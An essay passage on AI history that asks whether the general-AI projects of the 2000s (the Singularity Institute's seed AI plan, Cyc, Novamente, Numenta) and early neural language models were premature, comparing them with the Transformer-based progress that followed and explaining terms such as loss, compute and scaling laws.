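# The 2017 Transformer and the timing of AI progress: were the AI ambitions of the 2000s premature?

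## What does it mean for an AI ambition to be premature?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what otherwise takes human thought, and its researchers have often announced goals decades before anyone reached them. In the early 2000s, several small groups set out to build general AI, a system that could take on any intellectual task instead of one narrow job. Meanwhile, companies and universities were working on machine translation, speech recognition and digital assistants. Most of these goals took far longer than their backers hoped. Many came within reach only after 2017, when a team based mostly at Google published the Transformer, a new design for neural networks.

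*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed that a small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, should help create a "seed AI", a program able to redesign itself until it passed human intelligence, with a target date of 2010. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for a much narrower purpose, to translate English into German and French better and with less training. Yet all current frontier models use the Transformer, according to *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

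Those models now write most of the code at the companies that build them. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. OpenAI's president says the share there is 80%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*. Google's figure for April was 75% of new code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The companies may well count differently, and Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's filing does not define a "contribution". Still, all three figures are well above half. Software that helps to write its own successor now exists, sixteen years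 after Yudkowsky's target date, and it came out of work on translation.

### Three ways of being too early

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, published in Scientific American in 1972, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent called a claim premature if no simple series of logical steps connects its implications to accepted knowledge. He also thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore such claims, according to *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a later book on the idea. His criterion is better suited to a finding that nobody knows what to do with than to an engineering goal, because everyone in 2000 could see what a good translation program would be for and the difficulty was in building one.

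In their classification of AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala treat a plan as a conditional prediction that if someone carries out certain steps, the goal will follow. This separates a plan from a forecast of dates. Yudkowsky described 2010 as a deadline for outrunning other, more destructive technologies and said it was not the most likely date, so the missed deadline does not by itself refute his plan. Judging the plan requires knowing why the goal did not follow. The steps may have required more resources than anyone had, nobody may have known how to carry out one of them, or they may have led to a different result.

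An ambition is easiest to recognise as premature when the method exists, at least on paper, but the necessary computing power or data does not. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) gives the example of Charles Babbage, who designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because the parts could not be made precisely enough. Suitable electronics arrived about a century later. Data can also be missing. For English–French translation, Vaswani and colleagues used 36 million sentence pairs, all of which people first had to translate and digitise.

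The sign that an ambition lacked the means to succeed is that an old method starts to work, largely unchanged, once those means are available. Neural networks come close to fitting this description. Hooker dates most of the algorithms behind deep networks (those with many layers) to the 1960s through the 1980s. Ordinary processors handled the necessary arithmetic badly, and the networks gained wide acceptance only after researchers in the 2000s turned to graphics processors, or GPUs, which do many simple calculations in parallel. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats; a year later another team managed the same task with two cores and four GPUs. The networks of 2012 also relied on newer training tricks, so the old methods had changed somewhat.

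An ambition can be premature because nobody has a method that works, even when the machines and data are available. To show that the method was what was missing, one keeps the machines and data the same and changes the method. Vaswani and colleagues came close to this when they trained on the same public translation data as rival teams, reported how much computation each system had needed, and got better translations. It is harder to establish whether the old method would have achieved the same results with more machines. If so, the new method saved money and time, but the ambition had been premature for lack of machines.

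Other approaches would have failed on any computer people could then imagine. Moore's law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, set a rough limit on what they could imagine. A planner in 2000 could expect about 32 times as many transistors by 2010. If an approach needed a million times as much computing power, or would not have worked with any amount, waiting for better hardware would not have helped.

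This last diagnosis is also the hardest to prove. The best evidence would be an approach that got everything its advocates asked for and still fell short. Symbolic AI, in which programmers write down knowledge and rules of reasoning by hand, is a candidate. It was the mainstream approach from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, and as Hooker notes, the favoured programming languages suited it and did not suit neural networks. Despite this advantage, it did not produce general AI. This is only limited evidence against the approach, because its computers were tiny by later standards and hardly anyone has since spent as much on hand-written rules as companies spend on neural networks.

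Someone else reaching the goal by a different method is weaker evidence that an ambition was premature, because the original method might still have worked. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a present-day version of this worry. Chips built to suit Transformers may hold back rival designs, such as diffusion models that produce text by refining a whole passage from noise, even if those designs would be better in the long run.

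A project can fail in more than one of these ways at once. Yudkowsky thought building a mind would take a great deal of ingenious hand design, and rejected the view that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. If he was wrong, faster computers in 2005 would not have saved the plan, though it may also have lacked computing power.

Hooker borrows from the opening of *Anna Karenina* the principle that success needs many things in place together, so the lack of any one is enough for failure. This makes it hard to tell why a project failed. If a project lacks both a method and computing power, it will still fail when given only the computing power, and an observer may wrongly conclude that computing power never mattered. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and any verdict about the projects of the 2000s faces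 the same difficulty.

### The basic terms

A neural network is a program made of simple arithmetic units, and its output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training means running the program on examples and adjusting the weights to reduce the errors. For example, a network might have a single weight that multiplies its input, and it might be trained on the input 2 with the correct answer 6. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2, which is too low, so training raises the weight a little and tries again until the weight is close to 3. Large networks have billions of weights, and training adjusts them all together.

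A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of text. After "She put the kettle on the", a good one gives "stove" a high probability and "Tuesday" almost none. It writes by picking a likely next piece, adding it to the text and predicting again. These pieces are called tokens, and they may be words or parts of words. For example, "kettles" might be split into "kettle" and "s". Vaswani and colleagues used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German.

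The loss measures how wrong the predictions are, so lower is better. For a language model, the usual loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives zero. Researchers report the average loss over many tokens.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a machine performs per second. The larger translation model of Vaswani and colleagues took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. Eight GPUs ran for three and a half days, or about 300,000 seconds, at a combined speed of roughly 7.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. A machine a thousand times slower could in principle perform the same operations, but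 would need about nine and a half years. In practice, a lack of computing power tends to make a calculation too slow to be useful rather than impossible.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of past training runs, that gives the loss as a function of compute, model size or data. A common form is L = a × C⁻ᵇ, where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by 0.9, a model with a loss of 3.0 would improve to 2.7 with ten times the compute and to 2.43 with a hundred times. A company can therefore estimate the loss of a large run before paying for it, but the formula does not predict which practical abilities the model will have at that loss.

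Algorithmic progress is the improvement of methods so that they reach the same performance with less compute. The translation results contain a small example. An earlier Google system scored 24.6 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, on English–German after 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training. The smaller Transformer scored 27.3 after 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a seventh of the compute. The size of the saving depends on what one measures, however. On English–French, the same small Transformer used about a fortieth of the older system's compute but scored lower, at 38.1 against 39.92.

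Researchers express such savings as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old one. If the factor stays fixed, more chips can make up for the lack of the new method, so lacking the method is much like lacking compute. If the factor grows with the size of the training run, the old method falls further behind as runs get larger, until no realistic budget can close the gap.

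### From LSTM to the present

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber publish long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network: it reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward. It becomes the standard for language. |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky announces *The Plan to Singularity* on 1 January, with 2010 as the target date. |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a deep neural network trained on GPUs, wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. |
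| 2014 | Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio add attention, a weighted average of information from all positions in a sentence, to a recurrent translation network. |
| 2017 | Vaswani and colleagues publish the Transformer, which keeps attention and drops recurrence. |
| 2019 | OpenAI releases GPT-2, a Transformer language model with 1.5 billion weights. |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, performs many tasks after seeing a few examples in its input. |
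| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November. |
| 2024 | OpenAI releases o1, a reasoning model, which produces a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. |
| 2025 | Anthropic releases a preview of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, in February. |
| 2026 | Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. In November a mathematician working with Claude proves the Riemann hypothesis. |

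Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, and Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* attributes most of that time to scaling up. On that reading, the method existed by 2017, but the means to scale it up took until 2022. However, the essay also lists a discovery under 2022, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method also developed in stages before 2017, since attention was already three years old when Vaswani and colleagues built the Transformer around it.

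More recent AI progress can be measured by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, counted in the time a person would need. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reported that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Anthropic puts the more recent doubling time at about four months, and cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, could complete tasks of at least 16 hours.

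As of December 2026, AI agents can do software work that takes a skilled person more than a day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October they completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. On 20 November, Claude and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, and two independent groups confirmed the proof within a day, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reported. A program that redesigns itself without people, the goal of the plan of 2000, does not yet exist. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August under human supervision, and was fully autonomous in none of the areas the company measured.

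## What did the general-AI projects of the 2000s plan to build?

Yudkowsky was twenty when he published *The Plan to Singularity*, a plan to build superhuman AI before anyone developed nanotechnology, machines able to build things atom by atom. He expected nanotechnology by about 2010 and thought it would make possible a war that nobody would survive. If nobody intervened, he expected AI to arrive around 2020, ten years too late to prevent the war.

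### The Singularity Institute's plan

The first product was to be Flare, a programming language that would store programs and data in one easily annotated format, so that an AI could eventually read and change its own code. Flare was easier to build and explain than an AI, and Yudkowsky hoped it would bring the institute contacts and credibility. The next product was to be Aicore, a free framework for programs that reason. Programmers would add a module for each subject they cared about. The module would let the AI represent the subject, notice simple facts about it, understand how those facts related to a goal, and invent a design that achieved the goal. For example, someone analysing a company's cash flow would write a cash-flow module, and Aicore would supply the planning and prediction. An AI that had learned to look for anomalies elsewhere could then look for them in the accounts.

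Yudkowsky wanted to start by selling cheaper software rather than artificial experts, a promise on which many investors had already lost money. The AI would help programmers find bugs and later design whole systems, because he thought source code was the natural subject for a machine mind. Profits would attract companies and volunteers, and their modules would accumulate. A final research project, Elisson, would turn the best version of Aicore into a seed AI.

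Yudkowsky hoped to have a first version of Flare within a year, an AI that did something impressive in two to three years, and a substantial body of users in four, which left six years for everything else. He called these development times wild guesses. The work would begin with two programmers, one of them himself, on about $100,000, with $300,000 available to keep it going for three years. The final program would run on the institute's own machines or on a supercomputer rented for a few days for a couple of million dollars. The two programmers were meant to start an industry that could reach the goal, since Yudkowsky did not expect them to reach it themselves.

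The evidence that any of this might work was thin for a ten-year project, and it came mostly from one program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko. Eurisko, from around 1980, searched for good designs using heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could use those heuristics to improve the heuristics themselves. The plan calls it the best existing example of a seed AI. It also describes Eurisko as the only serious attempt at a whole mind, and presents this as encouraging because it meant there was no long record of failure. Two years later, Yudkowsky (2002) conceded in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* that Eurisko's results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated. Its source code was not public, so outsiders could not easily check what it did or build on it.

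The plan soon changed. The institute opened on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the institute took that name in 2013), and by then Yudkowsky thought he could skip the industry and have a private team build the seed AI directly. He also came to think it needed less hardware. In June 1999, in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, he had wanted to make sure there would be "an Internet capable of running it". In January 2001, in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, he announced that he had worked out how to build it himself on a Beowulf network, which is a cluster of ordinary computers. In the same discussion, he cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The institute had not begun to write the AI, so it had no program to test that estimate against.

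The institute's best-known forecast also dates from 2001. Ben Garfinkel's essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022) quotes it: the final-stage AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute added that this was a guess and depended heavily on funding. That caveat is a fair defence of the central date but a weaker one of the range, because Yudkowsky also defended the range under his own name. In an October 2001 post called *Re: Posthuman Politics*, he wrote that 2005 to 2020 covered nine-tenths of the probability, and that he would stretch this to 2025 if nobody made an organised effort. Both periods have now ended. He also called a date of 2050 absurd and said he was exposing himself to a public test, which most forecasters avoid.

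### How a seed AI was supposed to work

The theory behind the plan went through several versions. Yudkowsky (2000) announced one in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* by writing, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." *General Intelligence and Seed AI* followed in May 2001 and *Levels of Organization* in 2002.

The 2002 version divides a mind into five levels. The lowest is code. The second is the sensory modalities, the machine's equivalents of sight or hearing, which might include a sense for source code. Concepts draw on the senses, thoughts combine concepts, and deliberation strings thoughts together to solve a problem. Yudkowsky argued that a mind needs all of its specialised parts at once and stops working if one is removed, as a body does without a heart. He blamed AI's earlier failures on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle that would explain all of intelligence.

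A post from the previous summer shows what this meant for a programmer. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Milestones for GISAI*, starts by getting each part to work alone, and then getting all of them to produce a single thought that the programmers have arranged in advance. Concepts come next, and his example is the number three:

1. Programmers write the concept "three billiard balls" by hand, so that the AI can recognise three balls and imagine them.
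2. They extend it to "three sets of four billiard balls" and to counting.
3. They write the concept "number" by hand.
4. They delete "three" and get the AI to form it again, at first with every step arranged, and later unaided in a simulated world where the concept is obviously useful.
5. The AI forms the concept "number" for itself.

Thoughts and deliberation would go through similar steps, from arranged to spontaneous. Yudkowsky guessed that people could teach the AI tic-tac-toe partway through. Throughout, heuristics like Eurisko's would improve one another in the background. Once the AI had enough general intelligence, it would rewrite itself in machine code, and after that people would mostly teach it instead of programming it. In the last phase, which he called a hard takeoff, it would keep improving without significant human help until it was well past human intelligence.

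Learning had a small place in this design. In *Re: Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky classed it as a weak form of self-improvement; in the strong form, a mind deliberately changes its own contents or code. Any learning the AI did, as with "three", would take place in a small world that its programmers had built for the purpose. The milestones don't call for a large collection of text or pictures. By contrast, programmers don't write "three" into a language model, which learns about the number entirely from text.

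Yudkowsky had considered neural networks and thought little of them. He wrote that people who used to boast that the networks shared the brain's parallel architecture should have claimed an earthworm's brain at most. But he also granted that people could train neural networks on any problem with "a sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power". This means the networks can learn anything that small changes can approach, if the computer is fast enough, which describes their later success rather well. He treated the condition about computing power as a limit on the method, but available computing power was the part that was about to change most.

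### Objections at the time

Not everyone on the mailing lists where Yudkowsky announced these plans was impressed. When he said he could build a seed AI on a Beowulf network, Samantha Atkins (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, asked where he had written it up and where the plans for development, funding and staffing were. She called the claims extravagant. She also criticized Flare, writing in July that she could hardly think of a more crippled way to build something so sophisticated.

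In *Re: PROJ: Flare*, Eugene Leitl (2001) made the objection that has held up best. He argued that a seed AI, a program able to rewrite itself, would be a number-crunching project that needed a great deal of hardware, even by the standards of machines a decade away. In his view, thinking well enough to do that would take far more computation than proving theorems or playing chess. He proposed a machine with many processors working in parallel, very fast memory, fast connections between the processors, and eventually a chip designed for the job.

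This is close to a description of the data centres that now train AI models. But Leitl's method was no better than that of the plan he was criticising. He expected to breed the seed by Darwinian evolution, with creatures competing inside a simulated world, and nobody has built general AI that way. His post shows good judgement about scale, but it can't be scored as a forecast because he gave no figure for the computing power.

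Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about how much computation intelligence requires. If intelligence depends mostly on good design, even a team of two, if clever enough, might build it on a cluster of ordinary computers, but not if it takes an enormous amount of calculation however good the design is. Yudkowsky believed for years that design mattered most. When he debated the future of AI with Hanson in 2008 and again in 2011, he still pictured a small team with a key insight, working in a basement. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and accumulated content. Garfinkel judges that AI progress has since looked more like what Hanson expected, but notes that Hanson did not foresee deep learning either.

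### Why the institute stopped trying to build AI

Flare never became a language in which anyone could build an AI, and the Singularity Institute never built the AI it had planned. The institute's project page (2001) named Dmitriy Myshkin as leader of Flare and said the first line of code was hoped for in late August. The institute already expected to start work on the AI before the language was ready, in which case the programmers would have to imitate Flare in Python. Flare's documentation from the same year promised that it would solve problems no other language realistically could.

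According to Garfinkel's essay, Yudkowsky had a successor to the 2002 theory by 2005 but was still describing a project for a few brilliant programmers. He later wrote on his website that everything he had produced up to 2002 was "completely obsolete". He no longer considered the levels of organisation useful for building an AI from scratch, although he still thought them a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved.

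By Yudkowsky's own account, the institute turned to safety because he came to think its early plans had badly underestimated how hard safety would be, rather than because it had failed to build anything. The 2001 milestones already required the AI to have a complete structure for "Friendliness", meaning lasting goodwill towards people, before it rewrote itself in machine code. Someone who believes that an AI with the wrong goals would be a catastrophe, and who does not know how to give it the right ones, has a good reason not to build it even if he can.

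Yudkowsky's research therefore moved to a formal theory of how a mind could modify itself and keep its goals. He used the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not currently want anyone killed. By 2010 Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues described the institute's aim in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* as reducing the risk of catastrophe from self-improving AI through research, education and conferences. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place.

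Garfinkel objects in an essay that this account leaves out a second mistake. The plans were unsafe, but they were also wrong about how to build AI and how soon it could be built, and Garfinkel could not find anywhere that Yudkowsky had addressed this. Both explanations can be true. An institute with a working prototype would have faced a harder choice in the 2000s than one without.

The plan was premature mainly because it lacked a method. Its modules and levels describe what a mind has to do, but most of the instructions for getting a machine to do it had yet to be found. Faster computers would not have helped, because there was no program to run on them. Whether a mind designed by hand could work with unlimited resources is still an open question, since the institute never had the industry that the plan originally described as necessary.

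The plan was arguably right about what AI would be good for. Its first intended product was software that finds bugs and helps write programs, which companies now sell on a large scale. In a later stage, people would tell an AI in ordinary language what program they wanted, which is roughly how many programmers work in 2026. The plan also expected AI that writes software to lead to better AI, and AI now does part of the research that goes into its successors. But the plan expected AI programmers to come from hand-written reasoning software, and they came instead from neural networks trained on text.

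### Cyc

Lenat had meanwhile drawn a different lesson from Eurisko. He thought such programs stopped producing new ideas because they had too little knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he started Cyc to supply that knowledge by hand. His staff wrote down common knowledge that encyclopedias leave out, such as the fact that people who die stay dead. They used a formal language based on logic so that the program could draw conclusions by combining statements. For example, it can infer that a swimmer gets wet from the statements that swimmers are in water and that water makes things wet. Cyc keeps incompatible statements in separate contexts, so that vampires can exist in the context of a novel but not in that of the real world.

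Entering knowledge by hand was meant to be temporary, since Cyc would learn the rest by reading once it had enough knowledge. Lenat hoped for this in the 1990s. Yudkowsky remarked in 2002 that even Cyc apparently did not reuse Eurisko's ideas, and he took this as a sign that the field treated programs as hypotheses to discard rather than tools to keep.

Among projects of its kind, Cyc is the closest example of an approach that got what its advocate asked for and still fell short. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc held some 24.5 million rules and statements, roughly a hundred times his estimate, and its makers had put in well over 1,000 person-years, about three times his estimate. Cyc found paying customers for specialised uses, but reading never replaced hand-entry as Lenat had planned. Computers also became thousands of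 times faster over those decades, but this did not bring about the change he was waiting for. The approach was most likely wrong, at least for general AI.

Lenat disagreed. In 2023, shortly before his death, he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models lack the reliable step-by-step reasoning that Cyc provides, and that future systems should combine the two. Their criticism is weaker now that language models can write long mathematical proofs that hold up when checked. Their proposal also makes Cyc only one component of an AI, a much smaller role than Lenat originally planned for it.

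### Novamente and Numenta

Ben Goertzel began Novamente in 2001, after his previous AI company, Webmind, ran out of money. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a mind needs many different parts, and *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), which Goertzel edited with Pennachin, includes both his design and Yudkowsky's. Unlike Yudkowsky, Goertzel had software to show, and he gave learning a much larger role.

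Novamente keeps everything it knows in one network of nodes and links. Each link has a number for how likely it is to be true and another for how much evidence there is. Other numbers record how much attention each item should get at the moment. Several processes work on this network. One reasons with the probabilities. If Rex is a dog with probability 0.95 and dogs bark with probability 0.9, it can add that Rex barks with a probability of at least 0.855. Another process evolves small programs by trial and selection. Goertzel bet that the processes would make up for one another's failures, so that when reasoning made no progress, evolution might produce a new idea. He called this cognitive synergy.

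In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk arguing that ten years might be enough to reach the Singularity if people really tried. Novamente's software controlled animals in virtual worlds, and in 2008 much of the design became an open-source project, OpenCog, which the Singularity Institute helped to start. Neither produced general intelligence. Goertzel has always blamed a shortage of money and people, and his projects never had anything like the budget of a large AI company. But if resources were all that was missing, two decades of faster hardware should have helped, and the synergy between the parts has yet to appear on any scale. The parts existed in the 2000s, but there was no method for combining them into a mind, and it is still unclear whether one exists.

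Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, founded Numenta in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George. His book *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee, argues that the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, does much the same thing everywhere, remembering sequences of patterns and predicting what comes next. Yudkowsky had already dismissed claims of this kind as physics envy.

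Numenta turned this into software called hierarchical temporal memory. Each region in a stack learns which patterns tend to follow one another. It passes a short label for the sequence to the region above and receives predictions back. With a melody, for instance, a low region would process the notes and a higher one would identify the likely tune, which would help the low region predict the next note.

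Of all these projects, Numenta came closest to what later worked, because language models also learn by predicting what comes next and get many abilities from that one task. But Numenta's regions adjusted themselves by local rules modelled on brain cells, while a deep network adjusts all its weights together to reduce a single measure of error. The local rules had some use in spotting unusual behaviour in streams of data, such as readings from computer servers, but they did not match deep networks on the tasks that made those networks famous.

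Hawkins would object to this comparison because his goal is to understand the brain, which learns from far fewer examples than a language model and runs on about as much power as a light bulb. He has also argued that deep networks are not truly intelligent. He may still be right that a better method exists, but his own did not start to work once computers became fast enough, so it lacked more than hardware. In the 2020s Numenta was selling software that made Transformers run faster.

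## Which neural-network ideas of the 2000s were sound, and what did they lack?

Unlike Numenta's software, a more ordinary kind of neural network took off as computers got faster. In the 2000s a few university groups were still training networks by backpropagation, the standard method since the 1980s for working out how much each weight contributed to the error, though much of the field thought it had already been tried and had fallen short. Several of these networks later succeeded with few changes, so they are the best evidence that some ambitions of the period lacked machines and data more than ideas.

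### A neural language model in 2003

The standard language models of the time were n-gram models, which estimated the probability of the next word by counting how often each sequence of n words occurred in their training text. If "on the" occurs 1,000 times and "on the stove" 20 times, the model gives "stove" a probability of 2% after "on the". Most sequences never occur, even in a very long text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10²⁵ sequences of five words. So these models mostly used the last two words, and fell back on shorter sequences when a count was zero. They also treated all words as unrelated, so counts of sentences about cats were no help with dogs.

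Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, replaced the table with a neural network. They wanted a model that had seen "The cat is walking in the bedroom" to find "A dog was running in a room" more likely as well, although the two sentences share only the word "in". Their network predicts a word in four steps:

1. It looks up a vector, a list of 30 to 100 numbers, for each of the last few words, and joins these lists end to end.
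2. It multiplies the joined list by weights and passes the totals through a layer of "hidden" units, which squash each total into the range from −1 to 1.
3. From the hidden units it calculates a score yᵢ for every word i in the vocabulary.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities with the formula P(i) = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ). With only three words and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%.

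Training adjusts the vectors along with the network's other weights. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, and similar vectors lead to similar predictions. Training on a sentence about a cat therefore also helps the network predict sentences about dogs. Today's language models still begin with a learned vector for each token and end with the formula in step 4.

Bengio and colleagues measured their results in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. They trained first on 800,000 words of the Brown Corpus, a collection of American prose. The best network reached 252 and the best n-gram model 312, which is 24% higher. On 14 million words of Associated Press news, the figures were 109 and 117, a gap they put at about 8%. Both of these networks averaged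 their predictions with those of an n-gram model. On the Brown Corpus, every network also beat the best n-gram model without this averaging, though the weakest did so only narrowly. Using four previous words instead of two improved the networks but not the n-gram models.

The news run took about three weeks on 40 processors and made only five passes through the text. Its performance on unseen text had not started to worsen, so a longer run would probably have helped. Scoring all 17,964 words in the vocabulary for each prediction took 99.7% of the arithmetic, and an n-gram model does not have to do this. A rough estimate from the network's size puts the whole run at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about a five-thousandth of what the larger Transformer of 2017 needed. One of the eight GPUs that trained that Transformer could in principle have finished the news run in about seven minutes.

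The network's advantage was much smaller on the news text, the larger collection, so a sensible reader in 2003 could have wrongly concluded that counting would catch up as the amount of text grew, with a fraction of the computation. The comparison was a little unfair to the network, because it had only 60 hidden units on the news text, while the best network on the Brown Corpus had 100. More text called for a bigger network, but three weeks on 40 processors was already a lot for a university.

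The 2003 method remained in use for more than a decade. Holger Schwenk and colleagues used it in translation in 2006. In 2014 Jacob Devlin and colleagues built a translation system around it and won the best-paper award at the field's main conference. According to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023), that award marked a change in the establishment's attitude to neural networks.

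### Trillions of words from the web

Text was also scarce until the web grew. The Brown Corpus, with just over a million words, was the standard collection for three decades. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained four learning programs on up to a thousand times as much text to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". The worst program trained on a billion words got about 96% right, while the best one trained on a million got 85% to 88%, according to KubeDojo's *The Accidental Corpus*. All four were still improving at a billion words. Banko and Brill chose this narrow task partly because correctly written text already contains the answers, so nobody has to label anything, which is also true of predicting the next word.

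In 2006 Google released counts of word sequences from about a trillion tokens of public web pages, leaving out sequences that occurred fewer than 40 times. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described Google's system for training n-gram models on up to two trillion tokens, over 100,000 times the size of the 2003 news dataset. The largest models contained 300 billion n-grams.

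At that size, even counting needed a simpler method. The best n-gram models moved some probability from sequences that occurred in the text to sequences that did not. Google's replacement, which its inventors called Stupid Backoff, uses the plain frequency if the sequence occurs in the text. If it doesn't, the program drops the earliest word, tries again and multiplies the result by a penalty. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) suggest a penalty of 0.4 in a patent application. If "my red wheelbarrow" never occurs, but "wheelbarrow" follows "red" once in 10,000 times, the score is 0.4 × 0.0001, or 0.00004. Such scores are not true probabilities, but as the data grew, the method came close to the quality of the earlier models.

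Web text helped the translation systems of the time judge how natural an English sentence was. To translate a French sentence f, a system looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of P(e) × P(f | e). The first factor measures how natural the English is, and a system can learn it from any English text. The second measures how well the English accounts for the French, and a system can learn it only from sentences that people have already translated.

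At a workshop in 2005, Franz Och of Google showed a bar chart in which translation accuracy kept rising as the amount of text grew to more than a trillion words. Saphra and colleagues, one of whom was in the audience, recall academics leaving close to despair. They also point out that each equal gain in quality on the chart took twice as much text as the one before. Ten more such gains would take 1,024 times as much text, and Google was already using two trillion tokens. Researchers who later added models built from a public crawl of the web gained between 0.5 and 1.4 BLEU points, a useful but modest improvement.

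In language processing, n-gram models came closest to getting all the data and computing power their advocates could have wanted. Google's statistical translation system was still a lookup table of phrases when a neural system replaced it in 2016. Its returns from more data had diminished, but Saphra and colleagues show a very similar curve for modern language models, so diminishing returns do not explain its failure. It more likely failed because two trillion tokens only added entries to the table, and it still could not apply its counts for "cat" to "dog". The neural network of 2003 could generalize in this way but was far too slow to train on the text of the web.

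### Predicting text as a test of intelligence

In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter offered €50,000 for programs that could compress 100 million bytes of Wikipedia into the smallest file. He was betting that something close to next-word prediction could lead to general AI, which few people in the 2000s expected. Compression and prediction are almost the same task, because a compressor that gives the next character a probability p can store it in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make a smaller file. A character given a probability of one half takes one bit, and one given a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten.

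Hutter argued that the best possible predictor would have to be intelligent, because what comes next in a text depends on grammar, facts and sometimes reasoning. For example, a program that can multiply needs almost no space to store the answer after "17 × 23 =", unlike a program that only knows common phrases.

But most of a text is much easier to predict than that. Alexander Ratushnyak, the first winner, got the file down to about 17.1 million bytes, or 1.37 bits per character. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had used guessing games to estimate that English carries roughly 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter for a human reader. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Wikipedia's file is full of formatting codes, but nobody would have said that Ratushnyak's program was nearly as intelligent as a reader. Spelling and stock phrases account for most of the bits, and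 reasoning saves only the last few. Hutter's argument covered what a perfect predictor must be able to do, but not which abilities would appear along the way, or at what score.

Language models have since largely borne him out, though companies now train them in other ways as well. But such models could never have won his prize. The rules count the size of the program as well as the compressed file, and they require the program to run within hours on one ordinary processor. A language model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 1,400 times as large as the text it would have to compress. Without the size rule, an entrant could simply hide the text inside the program. The contest had about the right goal, but its rules excluded the computing power needed to reach it, and the winning programs were ingenious mixtures of many small predictors.

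### From a training trick to faster chips

In 2006 the best-known explanation for the weakness of deep networks was that nobody knew how to train them. The error signal tends to fade as it passes back through many layers, so the early layers hardly learn. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006), Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh got around this by training one layer at a time, without labels, to model the data coming in from the layer below. The resulting weights were a good starting point for ordinary training of the whole network. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network had an error rate of 1.25%, better than the leading rival methods. The paper drew many researchers back to neural networks, and it seemed that deep networks had lacked a training method.

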